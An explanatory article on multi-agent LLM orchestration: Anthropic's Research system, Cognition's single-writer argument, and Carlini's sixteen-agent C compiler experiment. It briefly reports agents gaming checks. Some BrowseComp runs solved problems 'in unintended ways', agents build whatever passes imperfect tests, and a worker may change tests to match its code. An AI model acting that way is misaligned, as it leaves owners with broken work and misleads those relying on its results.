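# Orchestrating several language models, and the shift from writing code to specifying tasks for agents

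## What it means to orchestrate language models

A language model takes in text and produces more text. Orchestrating language models means having several of them work on one job, with an arrangement that determines which model does what, in what order, and what happens to the results. People do this for research, writing and software. Software engineers who work this way now write a description of the program they want and a way to test it, and leave most or all of the code to models.

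### One small job, from request to merged code

*The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), the write-up of a talk to programmers, uses the job of adding search to a small bookmarking web application as a demonstration. The explanation uses most of the vocabulary of orchestration.

The smallest unit is the model call, in which a program sends text to a model and gets text back. Providers charge by the token, the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call has to include all the information the model needs, such as the request, the relevant files and the conversation so far. All of it has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can process at once.

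One call could return a plausible search function, but it could not look up how this application stores its bookmarks or run the function to see if it works. For that, the model needs tools, which are commands that open files, change them and run tests. An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing its own next step until it judges the task done. Because the model only outputs text, ordinary software called a harness has to start it, run its commands, pass messages and store results. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, is a harness with one of the company's Claude models inside.

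The loop processes a lot of text. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), the programming model Qwen3-Coder-Next averages 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on SWE-rebench, a collection of software tasks. That is about 52,000 tokens a turn, most of it presumably earlier material that the harness resends with each call.

In Osmani's demonstration, the owner types a single request for a team of three agents to add search. The agent that receives it becomes the orchestrator, which splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Each part goes to a worker (also called a "subagent") with its own context window. One worker writes the search function on the server, and another writes the search box on the page. The third writes tests, and has to wait until there is something to test. When the server worker finishes, it sends the page worker a description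 of what the search function accepts and returns, and the harness lets the test worker start. A finished worker sends a report, called a handoff, to whoever delegated the task, and the orchestrator may see little else of the work.

Two agents that change the same part of a file produce a merge conflict, which someone has to resolve. Osmani advises giving every file one owner and every agent its own working copy of the code. He also has the harness run the tests whenever a worker marks a task complete, and the worker continues if they fail. An automatic check like this, such as a test suite or a compiler, is called a verifier. Once the tests pass, a person reads the changes and merges them into the main copy of the program, which adds search to the bookmarks.

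### Who decides the next step

A program can combine several model calls without an orchestrator. Anthropic's December 2024 guide *Building effective agents* describes five arrangements, which differ mainly in how much of the sequence of steps the programmer fixes in advance.

In a fixed chain, the programmer decides the sequence of steps in advance. For example, one call to a model writes an outline, a few lines of ordinary code check that the outline meets certain criteria, and a second call writes the document. The chain is slower than a single call, but each call has an easier task, so it makes fewer mistakes.

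A router leaves one decision to a model, which is where to send each request. The model sorts the request into a category and sends it to the prompt or model that suits it, so that easy questions go to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The steps after that are fixed. The arrangement depends on the request being sorted correctly.

With parallel calls, the programmer again decides in advance how to divide the job, and ordinary code combines the outputs. Each call can handle a different part. Willison's *Building effective agents*, a commentary on Anthropic's guide of the same title, gives the example of a document whose pages go to separate calls. Alternatively, all the calls can check the same piece of code for security holes, each from a different angle, with the result decided by vote.

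None of this suits a job whose parts nobody can list beforehand. For example, the number of files that must change to add search to the bookmarks depends on how the application is built. An orchestrator with workers fits better, because the orchestrator reads the request, divides the job while the program runs, and can add parts when the first results come in. Some systems use a strong model as the orchestrator and cheaper ones as workers. The weakness is that everything passes through one agent. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a code review in which the security worker finds a flaw in the login procedure that is relevant to the architecture worker's task. The orchestrator has to identify the connection and pass the finding on, and details often get lost over several such handoffs.

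The fifth arrangement is a loop in which one model writes and another, the reviewer, examines the finished output and reports faults. The programmer builds the loop, and the reviewer's verdict decides whether there is another round. (An adviser, by contrast, is a stronger model that the writer consults while still working.) Anthropic's later guide warns that a reviewer with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will approve whatever it gets. It also warns that the two models can go back and forth without converging, so the programmer should cap the number of rounds.

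Osmani's team doesn't quite match any of the five. It has an orchestrator, but the workers pick their own tasks from a shared list and write to each other directly. This reduces the orchestrator's work, but it also lets several agents influence the next step, which can go badly, as it did in an experiment described below.

### Keeping each context small

One reason to divide a job is that models use a full context window less well than a half-empty one, a problem usually called context rot. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes it partly to the models' design, in which every token can attend to every other, so that *n* tokens form *n*² pairs to keep track of, and partly to training data in which short texts outnumber long ones. Anthropic describes the decline as gradual. A worker may use tens of thousands of tokens on reading and false starts, then return a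 summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, so the rest stays out of the orchestrator's context.

The decline starts earlier for some models and tasks than for others. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test of nine models on understanding long code, in which performance fell substantially beyond 32,000 tokens, although the makers advertised windows of 128,000 to a million. Those models are now old and the threshold will have moved, but the problem persisted in 2026. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) followed four flagship models through long searches and found that they gave up or offered hesitant wrong answers long before the window was full, even on easy queries that they seemed able to solve.

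Some evidence suggests that agents fail because of the number of steps rather than the length of the context. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) starts from the observation that if an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, it completes *H* dependent steps with probability of about *r* to the power *H*. At 99 percent per step, a hundred-step job succeeds about 37 percent of the time, however well the context is managed. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain from node to node. Seven of nine models managed two steps every time, but at sixteen steps the best of them succeeded in a third of the attempts. To separate the number of steps from the length of the text, Mittal then ran other tasks with the same number of operations but a shortened history. Each doubling of the steps lowered the log-odds of success by 0.69 with the shortened history, against 0.44 with the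 full one, whereas shortening the history should have helped if long context were the cause.

The tasks were artificial and the models mostly small or old (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku), so the numbers won't carry over to current systems. The result is still relevant to how to divide work. Mittal did not test giving a worker a fresh start on a shorter task with its own brief, which differs from cutting an agent's history because cutting discards the agent's earlier reasoning. But if the number of steps causes most of the drop in performance, splitting a job into ten parts leaves the total number of steps unchanged, so the gain would have to come from checking each part before the next one builds on it.

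### Speed, and Amdahl's law

The other reason is speed, and here there is a ceiling that anyone can calculate. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a program that must run in sequence limits what extra processors can do for the whole. If *p* is the share of the job that can run in parallel and *n* the number of processors, or agents, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

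Suppose a job takes one agent an hour and 10 percent of it is serial, meaning that it can't be divided among agents. That part takes six minutes however many agents work on the job. Sixteen agents can share the other 54 minutes of work and finish it in just under three and a half, so the whole job takes about 9.4 minutes, a speed-up of 6.4 times. A hundred agents would reach 9.2 times, and no number of agents would reach 10. *Amdahl's Law for AI Agents* (2026), a post by the software vendor Electric, applies this limit to work with agents. In the bookmark job, the serial part includes splitting the task at the start, merging at the end, and the test worker's wait for the server.

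Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested the formula on real teams. They gave one to five copies of the same model a set of twenty small programming tasks and varied how many of the tasks depended on one another. When the experimenters assigned the tasks beforehand, the formula held as an upper bound. Teams gained most when eighteen of the twenty tasks were independent, with a typical speed-up of 2.19, and gained almost nothing when sixteen were linked by dependencies. The median over all the runs was 1.36. When the agents chose their own tasks, the median dropped to 0.88, which is slower than one agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started on functions whose prerequisites did not exist yet, and the median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. On the most serial jobs, teams with assigned tasks used on average 5.83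 times the tokens for a speed-up of 1.13.

Amdahl's formula accounts only for waiting, so it can never give a speed-up below 1. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes multiplying *n* by an efficiency *E* to account for coordination losses. At *E* = 0.5, sixteen agents count as eight, and the speed-up in the example falls from 6.4 to 4.7. This is a rule of thumb, and nobody can tell what *E* will be before running the job.

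*SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sources of loss when agents work in parallel. Workers spend effort finding out what the orchestrator already knows, and someone then has to reconcile outputs that don't fit together. Running tasks in parallel is therefore worthwhile only if the slowest task plus this extra work takes less time than running all the tasks in sequence. Suppose three tasks need 10,000, 8,000 and 6,000 tokens of output, and time is measured in tokens. They take 24,000 in sequence but only 10,000 in parallel, so parallel work is faster if rediscovery and reconciliation add less than 14,000.

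Their system, SquidAgent, estimates these quantities before it starts. It estimates in tokens because models predict their running time poorly. Across 59 tasks, the rank correlation between predicted and actual time was 0.16, compared with 0.77 for tokens. On a mathematics reference work, it ran six chapters in parallel, but four appendices full of cross-references were faster to produce one after another. Over nine tasks, all designed by the researchers, SquidAgent finished on average 2.6 times as fast as plain Claude Code.

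Part of that gain comes from starting every worker with a copy of the orchestrator's whole session, so that it has nothing to rediscover. This works against the first reason for dividing the job, since each worker's context is now full of planning that may not concern it. A designer has to give up some of one advantage to get the other, unless the parts need little shared knowledge. In *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together*, Epoch AI expects large gains from multi-agent systems only on jobs that can be split into such parts. It believes that most economically relevant work can be, but calls the actual share an open problem.

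### From a line to a specification

Amdahl's law assumes a job of fixed size. Surfing Complexity's blog post *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) contrasts this with computer scientist John Gustafson's observation that people with more processors take on larger problems rather than just finishing the old ones sooner, and that larger problems tend to have a larger share of work that can be done in parallel. Something similar has happened with programming tools, as engineers now hand over larger pieces of work at a time.

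Autocomplete offered the rest of a line, which the engineer accepted or rejected within a second. Chat assistants could write a function from a one-sentence description, and the engineer pasted it in and tried it. With agents, the engineer could delegate a feature or a repair that touched several files. Anthropic's 2024 guide already described a move "from code completion to autonomous problem-solving", with agents fixing real faults from a written description alone. With an orchestrator, the engineer can hand over a specification for a whole program, which states what is wanted through prose, tests, existing software to imitate, or a mixture of these. Osmani said in March 2026 that most developers had worked with a single assistant six months earlier, and that the most productive ones now coordinated several agents, though most developers had not got that far. This is a practitioner's impression,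 not a count. He also gives no measurements for his claim that three focused agents "consistently outperform" one generalist given three times as long, which is in some tension with the median of 1.36.

His point about specifications is easier to accept because the bookmark search illustrates it. "Add search" leaves open whether a query should match only titles or web addresses too, and what an empty query returns. An engineer who writes the code answers these questions along the way, often without noticing. When three workers share the task, the one writing the server code may search only titles while the one writing tests checks for addresses too. The tests then fail even though each worker acted reasonably, and changing the tests to match the code, the quickest fix, may give the owner a search that misses half of what she wanted to find.

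## Anthropic's Research system: parallel agents that read

The bookmark workers had problems because each was building part of the same feature. Agents that only look things up avoid most of these problems, since one agent's web search doesn't change anything that another agent relies on. Anthropic launched a product of this kind, called Research, in April 2025. It answers questions by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected sources. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, June 2025) explains how it works and what went wrong in earlier versions. In the version Anthropic tested, the orchestrator, or "lead agent", was Claude Opus 4 and the workers were the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

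### One query, from plan to citations

One of the test queries asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The AI Engineer's newsletter issue *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* counts 65 such companies, which means at least 65 searches, plus a few hundred more to sort out ambiguous names.

The lead agent first plans how to approach the query. It then saves the plan outside its context window, because the harness cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens and the plan could be lost on a long job. For the query about board members, a sensible plan would split the list of companies into groups.

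Next the lead agent starts its workers, usually three to five at once. With five, each would get thirteen companies. Willison's blog post *Anthropic* (2025) quotes the prompt for this step, which tells the lead agent to do any quick preliminary checks itself and leave the long searches to the workers.

Each worker searches in its own context window. Its prompt describes a loop in which it reviews what it has found and what is missing, chooses a tool and a query, runs the search and updates its view. It can run three or more searches at once. Anthropic told the workers to start with short, broad queries and narrow them later, because by default they wrote long, specific queries that returned few results. When it finishes, each worker reports its findings to the lead agent.

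The lead agent combines the findings and judges whether they answer the query. If some companies are missing, it can start more workers or change the plan. Once it has enough, the harness passes the findings to a separate citation agent, which finds the passage in the source documents that supports each claim in the report. The user then receives the report with its citations.

A single Opus 4 agent, which searched one step at a time, failed to find the answer to this query. The team of agents succeeded. However, the lead agent waits for every worker in a batch to finish before it does anything else, so one slow search can delay the whole job. During the wait, the lead agent can't redirect a worker that has gone off course, and the workers can't tell each other what they have found. Letting the agents run independently would remove the wait, but Anthropic expected it to make results harder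 to coordinate and errors more likely to spread.

### What a worker needs to know

In early versions, the lead agent gave its workers short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Both interpretations of the instruction were reasonable.

Anthropic concluded that a delegation should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and clear boundaries. For the semiconductor query, one worker's brief might be to find the causes of the 2021 car-chip shortage, using company filings and the trade press, and present them as a dated list of events with a source for each. The brief would also exclude anything after 2022, because another worker is covering that period.

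Clear task boundaries keep workers from duplicating each other's work. Specifying the output format helps the lead agent combine the results, which is hard if one worker returns a list of dates and another an essay. Guidance on tools and sources keeps workers from searching the web for something that exists only in the company's Slack messages. It also affects the quality of the sources they use. Testers of the early system noticed that the agents tended to choose websites written to rank highly in search engines over academic papers and personal blogs, so Anthropic added advice on judging sources to the prompts.

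Even a tool's description can mislead a worker. Anthropic had an agent test a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite the description to prevent the failures it encountered. Agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40 percent less time.

Lecture slides from UT Austin turn Anthropic's list into a "four-field contract" and add a budget and a stopping rule. In their example, a worker has to find out why a PDF schedule is out of date. It must return the cause, the file and line that prove it, and one minimal fix, without editing anything. It may read files in two folders, and it must stop after finding one testable cause or after twelve minutes. A stopping rule like this would have helped Anthropic's early agents, some of which kept searching when they already had enough or scoured the web for sources that didn't exist.

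### Matching effort to the query

The early system also started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. Models are poor judges of how much work a question deserves, so Anthropic put rules of thumb in the lead agent's prompt:

| Query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a simple fact | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 workers | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 workers, with clearly divided responsibilities | no figure given |

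A comparison therefore takes 20 to 60 tool calls in total. Since the lead agent usually starts three to five workers at a time, complex research presumably takes several rounds. The rules are instructions to a model, so they do not guarantee that the lead agent will classify a query correctly.

### The 90.2 percent, and what it compares

On Anthropic's internal research test, the team of agents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. This is a relative improvement, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the team would have scored about 76. Anthropic did not publish the scores or the queries. It said that teams of agents do especially well on questions that split into many independent searches, like the board-member query, so the advantage is probably smaller on other questions.

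Grading is another source of uncertainty, because research reports rarely have one correct answer. Anthropic used a language model to grade outputs on factual accuracy, citations, completeness, choice of sources and efficient use of tools. Anthropic first tried several graders for the different criteria, but a single model call that returned scores from 0 to 1 and a pass-or-fail grade agreed best with human judgement.

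The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By that measure, a team uses nearly 4 times as many as a single agent, although some of these tokens come from the cheaper Sonnet 4. The comparison therefore changed both the number of agents and the number of tokens used.

Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems "work mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". Its evidence comes from BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure information on the web. Token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 percent.

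The number of agents is not among these three factors. If the analysis included runs with different numbers of agents, which Anthropic doesn't specify, then dividing the work probably helped little beyond allowing the system to use more tokens. But the figure is a correlation, so it can't show that a single agent would have done as well with the same number of tokens. In June 2025, a single agent would have struggled to use that many because its context window would have filled up. Workers with separate context windows avoided this limit, which may be the best argument for the design at the time.

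An experiment can separate the two explanations only if it gives a single agent and a team the same budget, as *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) did. Anthropic also found that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

Anthropic reports that running workers and searches in parallel cut research time by up to 90 percent on complex queries, but the comparison is with its own earlier agents, which searched one step at a time.

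### Anthropic's later advice: fewer agents

By January 2026 Anthropic was recommending teams of agents more cautiously. Its *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* puts their token use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on equivalent tasks. It presents thoroughness as the main benefit of parallel work, because the extra computing often makes a team slower overall than a single agent. This is compatible with the 90 percent saving, since a team can be faster in parallel than in sequence and still be slower than one agent that reads less. Anthropic had also seen customers spend months building elaborate teams, only to find that improving a single agent's prompt gave equivalent results.

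Newer models score modestly higher on BrowseComp with several agents than with one. In the revised system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the test report that accompanies the model), Anthropic gives 83.73 percent for a single agent and 86.57 percent for several. Both figures are slightly lower than those it first published, because it later found more runs that had solved problems in unintended ways. For Claude Opus 4.8, Steel.dev's *BrowseComp*, a leaderboard of published scores, lists 84.3 percent for a single agent and 88.5 percent for several.

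These differences of 3 to 4 points can't be compared directly with the 90.2 percent, which comes from another test. When a single agent already gets 84 percent right, a team can add at most 16 points. The teams gave about 17 percent fewer wrong answers with Opus 4.6 and 27 percent fewer with Opus 4.8, which may be worth paying for if mistakes are expensive.

A single agent can also use many more tokens than it could in 2025. Steel.dev lists Claude Opus 5 at 90.8 percent as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. Whenever its context reached 200,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, replacing older material with a summary so that the agent could continue. The score doesn't show how much compaction contributed, because Opus 5 is also a better model than its predecessors, but a full context window is now a weaker reason to start more workers.

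Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises some customers to merge their worker agents back into one. The German site KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Many companies had built systems that resembled their organisation charts, with separate teams building agents for invoices, shipping and returns. Details were lost at every handoff, and each team measured its own part while nobody measured the overall result. Anthropic recommends one agent that loads instructions and tools when it needs them. One customer found this about twice as fast as its earlier team of agents, but neither the customer nor the task is identified.

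The advice concerns business processes like these, and Anthropic has continued to build large teams of agents for other work. In November 2026 it announced that 1,000 agents with a shared database had reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A formal proof suits a large team unusually well because it consists of many smaller results and software can check each one.

### Cognition's objection

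A day before Anthropic described Research, its competitor Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin, had published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, co-founder Walden Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator that has to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It assigns one worker a moving background with pipes and another a bird that moves up and down. The first misinterprets its task and produces scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original, and the orchestrator has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

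Yan thinks that sending each worker the user's original request isn't enough. By the time an orchestrator divides a real task, it has usually talked with the user and examined files, and any detail from that history could affect how to interpret the request. He therefore recommends giving workers the full record of what the orchestrator did. SquidAgent later did this by starting every worker with a copy of the orchestrator's session.

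Two workers given the same full record of what happened before they started can still choose different visual styles, because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results." An agent that writes code makes many such decisions without reporting them, as the workers on the bookmark search did. Unlike a merge conflict, which is visible, incompatible assumptions in different files can go unnoticed until the program misbehaves.

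He concludes that developers should default to a single agent that works through the task in order, so that every action follows from everything before it. For tasks too long for one context window, he suggests a second model that condenses the history into key events and decisions. He admits this is hard to get right, and Cognition trained a smaller model for it.

Yan supports the argument with an invented example and a real precedent, but gives no measurements. In 2024, many programming tools, including Devin, had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model often misread the description when it was slightly ambiguous, and tools now more often have one model both decide on the edit and make it. A description of a whole feature can be misread in many more ways than a description of a single edit, although newer models misread instructions less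 often.

Yan also considered whether agents could settle their differences by talking, as engineers do, but judged that the agents of 2025 couldn't do this much more reliably than a single agent could do the work alone. In the programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files, which is consistent with Yan's judgment. He still held his view in September 2025, when jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compared passing context between agents to a game of telephone.

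The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Anthropic also thought most coding tasks had fewer parallel parts than research, and agents were not yet good at coordinating with each other in real time. Yan approved of Claude Code, which in June 2025 used workers mainly to answer questions and never ran them at the same time as the main agent. This kept what the workers read out of the main agent's context without letting them make decisions about the code.

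Agents that read also make unstated decisions. One worker might list a director who has announced her departure, while another leaves such people out. But the lead agent receives both lists before anyone builds on them, and it can ask again. The output format can also specify in advance whether to include departing directors. When agents write code, others may build on one worker's choice before anyone compares it with the rest.

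Anthropic's guide from January 2026 similarly advises dividing programming work by the information each part needs. An agent that writes a feature should therefore also write its tests, because it already has the reasons for the design in its context. Osmani's bookmark team instead had a separate worker for tests. In one experiment Anthropic describes, a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Components with a fixed interface can still go to separate agents, and an agent that only runs existing tests needs little of the history.

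### One writer, and managers

Ten months after his first post, Yan revised his position. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one job, but only one of them writes. The others contribute information or judgement. For example, Devin can query another agent about a codebase, though Yan considers such read-only helpers closer to tools than to collaborators. Cognition also uses a reviewer and an adviser it calls a "smart friend".

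Yan gives two reasons for the change. Models had become better at using tools, recognising the limits of their context and summarising their information for others, and demand had grown. Cognition's largest corporate customers increased their use of Devin about eightfold in six months, and planning, managing and reviewing the agents' work became the bottleneck. Some users had already written scripts that let one Devin manage others.

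Cognition then built this into the product for larger jobs, such as a feature that requires ten separate sets of changes or a migration that affects a dozen services. A manager Devin divides the task, starts child Devins, follows their progress and combines the results. Three faults in communication appeared:

- Managers gave instructions that were too detailed. They had learned to delegate small tasks, and on a larger one they prescribed solutions without knowing the code well enough.
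- Managers assumed that their children knew what they knew. A manager might refer to a decision that a child had never seen.
- Children did not pass on discoveries that mattered to the others. If one found that a shared database field had a new name, the rest could continue to use the old one.

Yan attributes the last fault to training that gave models no practice in settings where they needed to send such messages. Cognition worked on each fault separately and was still working on all three in April 2026. Yan gives no figures for how often a manager's jobs succeed.

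The first fault can be reconciled with Anthropic's finding that short instructions fail if the two concern different kinds of detail. Anthropic's lead agent specifies the result, the limits and the useful sources, and the worker decides how to search. Cognition's managers prescribed how to change code that the child agents would soon know better than they did. When delegating to a programming agent, it is therefore probably best to specify exactly what the change must achieve and which parts of the program to leave alone, and to let the agent that reads the code choose the method.

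Manager Devins also stretch the single-writer rule, since several children can be writing code for the same product. Yan answers that the manager coordinates each child's responsibilities without scattering the decisions among them. This works as long as the manager divides the work well, but the children can still make incompatible assumptions where their pieces meet, which is the Flappy Bird problem on a larger scale.

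Yan still rejects loose networks of agents that negotiate with each other, which he calls "mostly a distraction". He is also cautious about demonstrations in which many agents produced a 200,000-line web browser or a 100,000-line C compiler. These projects had a simple success criterion that software could check, whereas most commercial software also depends on people's taste and judgement. Agents writing a compiler, for example, can discover many of their conflicting decisions by testing whether it translates programs correctly.

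## A C compiler written by sixteen agents without an orchestrator

The C compiler that Yan mentions comes from an experiment that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in February 2026 in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler translates programmers' code into instructions a processor can run. C is an old and widely used programming language, and most of the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system is written in it. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on Carlini's compiler for two weeks, and none was in charge of the others.

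Carlini asked for a compiler written from scratch in Rust that was compatible with GCC, the established free compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. He specified some of the design but not how to carry it out. He had also used the project to test earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler couldn't compile any large real program.

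### Claiming tasks through git

Claude Code normally stops after a while to ask a question or report progress. Carlini's harness keeps each agent working by running Claude Code in an endless loop that starts a new session with the same prompt whenever one ends. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, decide what to do next and continue until the result is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop with a command that shut down the program running the loop.

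Each session takes place in a new container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. This protects the real machine, because the agents can run any command without asking for permission. It also means an agent starts with an empty context window and knows about earlier sessions only from files. Carlini therefore told the agents to keep detailed notes on the program and its current state. When stuck on a bug, they often kept a list of failed approaches. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026), a review by an experienced compiler writer, found an explanatory file in each of the 32 source directories, averaging 560 lines. Carlini's instruction to keep notes is a more likely explanation for these files than the reviewer's guess that they were edited prompts.

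The agents share their work through git, a program that records changes to files and combines changes from several contributors. A central copy of the compiler sits outside the containers, and each agent works on its own copy. To claim a task, an agent adds a small text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a folder called "current_tasks" and sends it to the central copy.

If two agents try to claim that task at the same moment, Git accepts the first file and rejects the second agent's update because the central copy has changed. The second agent then has to fetch the new version, where it finds the task taken and picks another. When an agent finishes a task, it fetches the others' changes, merges them with its own, sends the result to the central copy and deletes its text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini says the agents could resolve them.

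The agents had no other way to communicate, and each usually chose what seemed the most obvious next task. Letting agents choose their own tasks caused problems in the teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested, and Cursor also failed when it tried to coordinate agents through a shared file (described below). Separate working copies and one small file per task probably helped Carlini's agents avoid some of these problems. He doesn't report a run with a single agent, though, so it's unclear how much time the other fifteen saved.

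Carlini also gave some agents permanent roles. One merged duplicate code, since models often reimplement functions that already exist. Others worked on the compiler's speed, the efficiency of the code it produced, the documentation and the overall design.

### The tests as the specification

With no orchestrator to assign work, the agents relied on failing tests to find out what was missing. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents make mistakes. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem. He had asked for a C compiler, but in practice the agents built a program that passed the tests, and that program may compile C incorrectly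 wherever the tests have a gap.

One such gap appeared near the end of the project, when new features frequently broke old ones. Carlini added a continuous integration pipeline, which runs the tests automatically on each change, and stricter rules to keep out changes that broke existing code.

A calculation by Shape of Code illustrates why it helps to check parts separately. Errors accumulate across files as they do across the steps in Mittal's tests, so a model that gets each file right 90 percent of the time has practically no chance of getting all 351 files of the compiler right at once. If the compiler is instead divided into 32 parts of 11 files each, the model gets a part right about 31 percent of the time (the post misprints this as 3.1 percent), and thirteen attempts at a part give a 99 percent chance of at least one correct version. This assumes that errors are independent and that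 the tests can identify the correct version, so a weak verifier would undo the advantage.

Carlini also had to change how the tests reported their results. A person can skim thousands of lines of output, but they fill up an agent's context window. His tests therefore print a few lines at most and save the details to a file. If something fails, the word "ERROR" and the reason appear on the same line, so a simple text search finds both. The harness also calculates summary statistics in advance so that the agents don't have to recompute them.

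The agents also couldn't track time and would spend hours running tests instead of fixing the compiler. Carlini added a fast mode that runs a random 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent always gets the same sample, so a test that passed earlier and now fails shows that something has broken. Different agents get different samples, which spreads the testing across the suite. Sixteen independent 10 percent samples would cover about 81 percent of it, so complete coverage still requires new samples or full runs.

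### When every agent met the same bug

At first the work was easy to divide because the test suite contained hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent moved on to a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite or the programming language Lua, and tried to get it to compile.

This stopped working when the agents compiled the Linux kernel, which is a single program that needs all its parts to run. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the other agents' changes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one because almost none of the work could run in parallel (Amdahl's law). Claiming tasks didn't help because there was effectively only one task to claim.

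Carlini made it possible to divide the work among the agents again by using GCC, which already compiled the kernel correctly. A new test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the files compiled by the agents' compiler. If it failed, the agent could narrow down the fault by compiling some of those files with GCC too.

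Suppose the agents' compiler compiles 256 files and the kernel fails. The agent switches 128 of them to GCC and tries again. If the kernel now works, the fault is in the 128 switched files; otherwise it is in the other 128. Halving the group each time identifies a single faulty file after eight rounds. Another agent with a different random selection is probably looking for a different bug, so both can make progress.

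Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together. To find these pairs, Carlini used delta debugging, which removes parts of a failing case until only those needed to cause the failure remain.

The solution depended on GCC, a finished program that did the same job correctly and could take over any part of it. Someone building a new kind of product has no such program to compare it with. Carlini also had to recognise why the agents were stuck and redesign the test himself. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes a commenter who made a similar point about the human work behind the project. The agents wrote the compiler without hour-to-hour supervision, but a skilled engineer kept changing the conditions they worked under.

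### Results and failures

The experiment took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million, which is about a million read and 70,000 written per session. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines, so the agents wrote roughly 1,400 tokens per line. Most of those tokens were presumably reasoning, commands and code that they later replaced. Carlini says the total was a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but the $20,000 doesn't include his own time.

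He reports that the compiler passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including a demanding one from GCC, and can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three processor families. It also compiles SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

The compiler still needed GCC for some steps. On x86 computers, which include most PCs, Linux starts with 16-bit code that has to fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for this part. Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were also unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration. The code it produced ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs often broke something else. He concluded that the project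 had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6.

In an independent test, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the new compiler processed all 2,844 C files in one configuration of Linux 6.9 without reporting an error, but linking them into a kernel produced about 40,000 errors. This conflicts with Carlini's report of a working kernel. The tester used GCC only for the boot code and for files already written in assembly language, so the new compiler's own faulty assembler may explain the difference.

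The same tester compiled SQLite with both compilers and ran 42 database operations on each version. The operations took 10.3 seconds with GCC's optimisations off and 2 hours and 6 minutes with the agents' compiler, 737 times as long, although the answers were correct. A single query took 7,432 seconds of that time, while simple operations were at most about 7 times slower. The tester attributes the delay to the compiled code moving values through slow memory over a billion steps. But if each step took four times as long, the whole query would take only four times as long, however many steps it had. GCC's version finished the query in 0.047 seconds, too quickly for a billion steps, so the two versions were probably doing different amounts of work. The agents' compiler may have mistranslated part of SQLite in a way that affected its speed but not its answers, which a test that checks only answers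 would miss.

Some of the slowness was fixable. *lccc* is a modified version of the compiler that is better at keeping values in the processor's fast registers. Six small benchmarks compiled with it took at most 1.8 times as long to run as with optimised GCC. These are the project's own figures, and small benchmarks are a much easier test than a database.

### Reviews of the compiler

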